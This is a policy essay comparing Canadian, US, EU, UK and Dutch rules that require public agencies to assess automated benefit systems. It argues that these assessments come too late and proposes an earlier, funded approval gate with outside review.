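The imaginary benefits office chose to write down its need and its stopping condition, so a new manager could drop both. A binding rule would make that harder. Several governments already require public bodies to describe their automated systems, but most of these requirements take effect shortly before a system goes live, after the team has chosen its target variable and spent most of the money.

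### What governments require now

Canada comes closest to requiring a stated need. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and release an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into live use. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about how the department will manage them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

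The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Departments must describe the client needs the system will address, how they identified those needs, and any trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's objectives. They must also state whether they considered a process without automation. If they tick "yes," they must explain why they preferred automation, but there is no follow-up question if they tick "no." The list of possible motives includes "Use innovative approaches," so a department can openly declare a technology-first start and still proceed.

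In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. In the assessment, the agency must state the system's purpose and compare its expected benefit with existing processes. Because the comparison is only with existing processes, the benefits office could show that a fraud model beats its current reviews without ever trying the reminder. OMB also wants assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes," but does not define the phrase. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

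The European Union's AI Act treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, which need not match anything claimants need. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent." This duty applies during development and comes close to checking construct validity. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but they do not have to consider alternatives without AI. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

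In Britain, the Service Standard requires teams to study users and their problem, and the government's AI Playbook advises them to choose the right tool, which may not be AI. Central departments also publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Dutch government runs a public register in which agencies describe their algorithms, including Smart Check.

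| Instrument | Must the agency state the need? | Must it consider alternatives without AI? | When does the duty apply? | Who can refuse? | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | It must report whether it did | Draft at the start of design, final version before live use | The department's top official or the Treasury Board, for riskier systems | Final version |
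| US M-25-21 | Purpose and expected benefit | Only the existing process | Before deployment | The agency official who accepts the risk | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | No | Data duties during development, rights assessment before first use | Regulators can act against unlawful systems, but agencies do not need their prior approval | A summary, with exceptions |
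| UK Service Standard | Yes | Indirectly, by studying the whole problem | From the start of a project | Assessors can find that a service falls short | Assessment reports |
| UK transparency record | Purpose and benefits | The template has a field for alternatives | Once a tool is in a pilot or live use | Nobody | Yes |
| Dutch register | Purpose | Not specifically | Usually once a system is in use | Nobody | Yes |

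### Why a deadline before live use is late

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive does not apply to research or to systems running on sample data. The directive requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project, but the binding deadline for the assessment, which contains the questions about need, falls just before live use. A Canadian version of the benefits office could therefore train a model on its 20,000 files, test it and sign a contract before that deadline. Official guidance tells departments to complete one assessment at the beginning of design and another shortly before launch, and to publish the second, which should reflect "the system that was built."

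Outsiders who see only that version cannot tell whether the need changed. The Open Government Portal entry for a Canadian pay project gives the project's aim as eliminating a backlog of pay cases "by implementing an AI assistant." Employees with missing pay have a real need, but this aim already includes the solution. If the first assessment described only the backlog, a reader could see that the need came before the assistant.

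Researchers have proposed earlier deadlines. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) called for a review before an agency acquires a system, followed by a public comment period and a chance to challenge the agency. Under *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, teams would write a project summary during planning and scoping. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) helps government staff consult affected communities before adopting a system and explore other solutions. New Zealand's form, the *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire* (data.govt.nz), has a more direct question than Canada's about whether the algorithm is "the best solution for the issue." These changes would matter little if an agency could give a poor answer and proceed.

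### Who has the power to refuse

In Canada, the power to refuse a project depends on its risk score. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of points a project scores puts it in one of four levels. Under the directive's 2023 text, Levels I and II need no special approval to operate, Level III needs the approval of the deputy head (the department's most senior official), and Level IV needs the approval of the Treasury Board.

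Suppose a fraud model scores 90 points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the 77 points for managing risks, the scoring rules cut the model's score by 15% to 76.5 points, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. Good safeguards are worth rewarding, but the only official who had to approve the system no longer has to, and the department can earn the reduction without making the target more valid. Under the guidance, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower a project's level.

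The questions on the algorithm and its data cover bias, representativeness and stand-ins for protected characteristics such as ethnicity, but not how well the training label measures the need. The benefits office would have to disclose that its files are not representative, but it could omit that its reviewers never looked for underpayments.

In American agencies, an employee who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign off even if the reviewer objects. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," though the officer must report the waiver to OMB and the agency must publish a summary.

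That officer must also promote AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates." The post dates from the Biden administration, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes its holders as responsible for both compliance and championing their agency's AI strategy. An official whose success depends on adoption has little incentive to refuse a project, even if the waiver rules restrain them somewhat.

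### Which systems the rules miss

A rule limited to AI would have missed the automated benefit systems that did the most documented harm. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, so it would leave out a system like Michigan's MiDAS. MiDAS was also outside OMB's reach because a state ran it. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including systems that follow fixed rules, but not one that only automates a calculation or applies clear legal criteria. It would probably have covered Robodebt, because income averaging replaced the judgment of staff who used to investigate each discrepancy, though an agency might describe averaging as a calculation.

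The two countries also treat pilots differently. In Canada, a pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients counts as live use. In the United States, a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency lets people opt out where possible and applies the practices where practicable. A federal trial like Amsterdam's could be exempt in the United States but not in Canada.

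Canada's directive, too, has a large gap. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency because of the law that created the agency. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports from the federal AI register that the agency uses AI to detect fraudulent transactions, drawing on billions of historical records and user access logs.

### Evidence that the rules change projects

Canada's directive dates from 2019, so it has the longest record. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported early on that departments had completed only two assessments. The Canadian Bar Association later counted 23 on the government's portal, ten of them from the immigration department. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canadian rules.

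Canada's AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems, of which about 160 (39%) were in production. Dividing 23 by 160 would not give a compliance rate, because the two counts come from different dates, many of the registered systems make no decisions about clients, and some belong to institutions outside the directive. An auditor could estimate the rate by drawing 100 registered systems at random, working out which ones the directive covers, and checking whether each of those was assessed before launch.

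At least one assessment apparently came too late to help anyone decide whether to build the system, though it could still find faults. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness knew of only one assessment of ArriveCAN, an app that Canada introduced for travelers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The witness said the government completed that assessment a year and a half after introducing the app, and that officials had not reassessed the app after significant updates.

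Staff at the Treasury Board Secretariat recognized some of these problems. Their draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of the assessment's release and the reasons for automation among the issues for consultation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes having outside experts review the assessment as well as the system. It would also require departments, before launch, to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective, but it does not give the Secretariat the power to refuse a launch.

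Officials who work with the process say the assessments have improved somewhat. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, IT departments often completed the early ones, and quality improved when legal and subject specialists joined in. This is encouraging, though the assessments may have improved without any change to the systems they describe.

None of these accounts describes a project that the Canadian process stopped or redirected toward a different need. Such projects may exist, but if a team completes its first assessment, realizes that a new form would work better and abandons the model, it has no final version to publish. The government could make these cases visible by publishing first assessments, including those for abandoned projects.

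Registers are less likely to influence a project's goal because agencies usually fill them in after choosing one. Das and colleagues found that 86% of Canada's registered systems were for internal use, mostly to improve efficiency. The fields they list include a system's users, capabilities, data sources and results, but not the problem it was meant to solve or the alternatives. One entry describes an employment insurance system as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change." This makes the prediction clear, but not whether claimants needed faster payments, more accurate ones or both.

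Das and colleagues warn that registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise." This is a reasonable inference from the wording of the entries, but they did not study how officials use the systems. A register still helps people find a system they want to challenge, provided agencies fill it in. In March 2025, a British parliamentary committee reported that departments had published only 33 transparency records by that January.

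The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until late 2027, so no comparable evidence exists for them yet. American agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed OMB's minimum practices, but that documentation would not show whether any agency chose a better target.

### Using money as a lever

A funder can refuse to pay for a model until the agency has defined the problem, which may work better than asking the agency to enforce the rule itself. British digital projects normally begin with a discovery phase, in which a team studies the problem before building anything and may recommend stopping. A finance ministry could fund that phase separately and hold back the rest of the budget until it has seen the results.

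For the benefits office, the first payment would cover the £210,000 check of 1,000 claims and the trial of the new form and reminder. The company doing this work should not be allowed to bid for the model, since it would profit from finding that the office needs one. The office also needs a reason to accept a cheap solution. If it loses the whole budget when the reminder works, its managers will be tempted to find that the reminder failed. The ministry could let the office keep part of the money to correct underpayments.

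A buyer can also test a finished product before signing a contract. OMB tells agencies that cannot inspect a vendor's model to give the vendor evaluation data and examine the results. It also encourages them to check that the vendor has not trained on the test data. The benefits office could have the vendor score the 1,000 fully checked claims on the office's own computers, without seeing the answers. If nearly all 45 underpaid households got low scores, the office would know before it paid that the product did not meet its need.

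Buying an outcome takes more care than buying a product. Suppose the office pays a supplier £100 for each overpayment the supplier finds. The supplier will ignore underpayments and has no financial reason to prevent errors, because a prevented overpayment earns nothing. Paying for a lower rate of wrong payments would be better. But even with full checks of 1,350 households in each group, a measured fall from 10% to 7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The office should therefore pay a fixed sum for a clear improvement rather than a bonus for every tenth of a point.

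Even this contract rewards a proxy, because a supplier could lower the error rate by making the form so demanding that people with irregular wages stop applying. The office would need to track how many eligible households receive support and keep the right to end the contract if that number falls.

### The case against gates

A gate is a point that a project cannot pass without approval. Critics object that officials will write the required document after making the decision. ArriveCAN supports this view, and an experienced consultant could easily write a convincing statement of need for almost any product. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes that impact assessments remain "under-specified," with open questions about when they happen, who conducts them and whose interests count. These are good reasons to distrust a gate that requires only a form, but they apply less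 to one that requires evidence, such as a random sample of fully checked claims, which is much harder to invent afterward.

The delay these rules cause is a more serious problem than their supporters sometimes admit. In a White House (2025) statement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI "largely" on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The automation planned at the Department of Veterans Affairs could cut the average wait for a disability decision by 30 days. At two million claims a year, delaying it by three months would make about 500,000 claims take an average of 30 days longer, or some 15 million days in total.

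That calculation assumes that the tool works and makes correct decisions. Robodebt went live without a proper evaluation, and its speed only increased the number of unlawful debts. A gate should therefore be strict for systems that can take away money or care, and quick for systems that only speed up approvals. A tool that suggests headings for memos should not need one. The gate should also set a deadline for the reviewer, so that nobody can block a project by delaying the review.

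Requiring a stated need can also discourage experiments that help teams discover needs they had not considered. Canada exempts research partly for this reason, and the exemption is sensible as long as it ends when an experiment becomes an operational system.

Finally, an agency can pass a gate honestly by defining its need as savings. Canada's form lists lower costs among the acceptable motives, and an elected government is entitled to want them. A gate can prevent an agency from presenting savings as accuracy, but it cannot settle the political choice to pursue them. If the benefits office wants to recover £5 million, it should have to write that down, estimate how many households it will leave underpaid, and let claimants' representatives respond before it gets funding for the system.

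### What an enforceable rule would contain

The requirement must take effect before the choices it is meant to govern. For the benefits office, that means before it trains a model for operational use, signs a contract for one, or sets up a general-purpose model to handle real cases, whichever comes first. Research would be exempt as long as its results never affected a real household. The requirement would cover pilots on real households and fixed rules that replace an official's judgment.

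At that point the office would submit its specification, the results of trying or seriously studying a solution without AI, and a measurement of how well the proposed target tracks the need. If it had no measurement, it could apply for money to make one but not to build the system.

Someone outside the project would then decide. For a modest system, this could be the head of audit. A system that can stop payments or create debts needs a reviewer outside the agency, with the power to refuse and a budget that does not depend on the agency's savings. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients gave clear advice but had no power to refuse anything. Claimants' representatives might reasonably have the right to a written answer and to appeal to the reviewer, but not a veto over every project.

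The finance ministry should pay the vendor only after the reviewer approves. Without approval, the project would stop by default, and nobody would need the courage to cancel it. If the reviewer missed a deadline of, say, 30 working days, the decision would pass to a more senior official rather than being approved automatically, since automatic approval would reward an agency for overwhelming the reviewer with paperwork.

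The office would publish the first specification, the reviewer's decision and every later change to the need, the target or the measure of success, with dates. A project would need new approval if it changed "wrong payments" to "overpayments", but not if it replaced its model with a more accurate one for the same target. The office should put the first specification online before releasing any money, even if the reviewer refuses the project, and leave out only details that would help someone commit fraud.

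The rule should also include a way to catch false statements, since Australian officials withheld the problem with averaging from Cabinet. The reviewer should be able to demand legal advice, emails and test results. Each year, the reviewer should also audit a random sample of approved systems against new, full checks. Officials who knowingly misled the reviewer would face discipline. An agency that used a system without approval would have to suspend any debts or cuts the system had produced until a person, at the agency's expense, had checked each one against the evidence.
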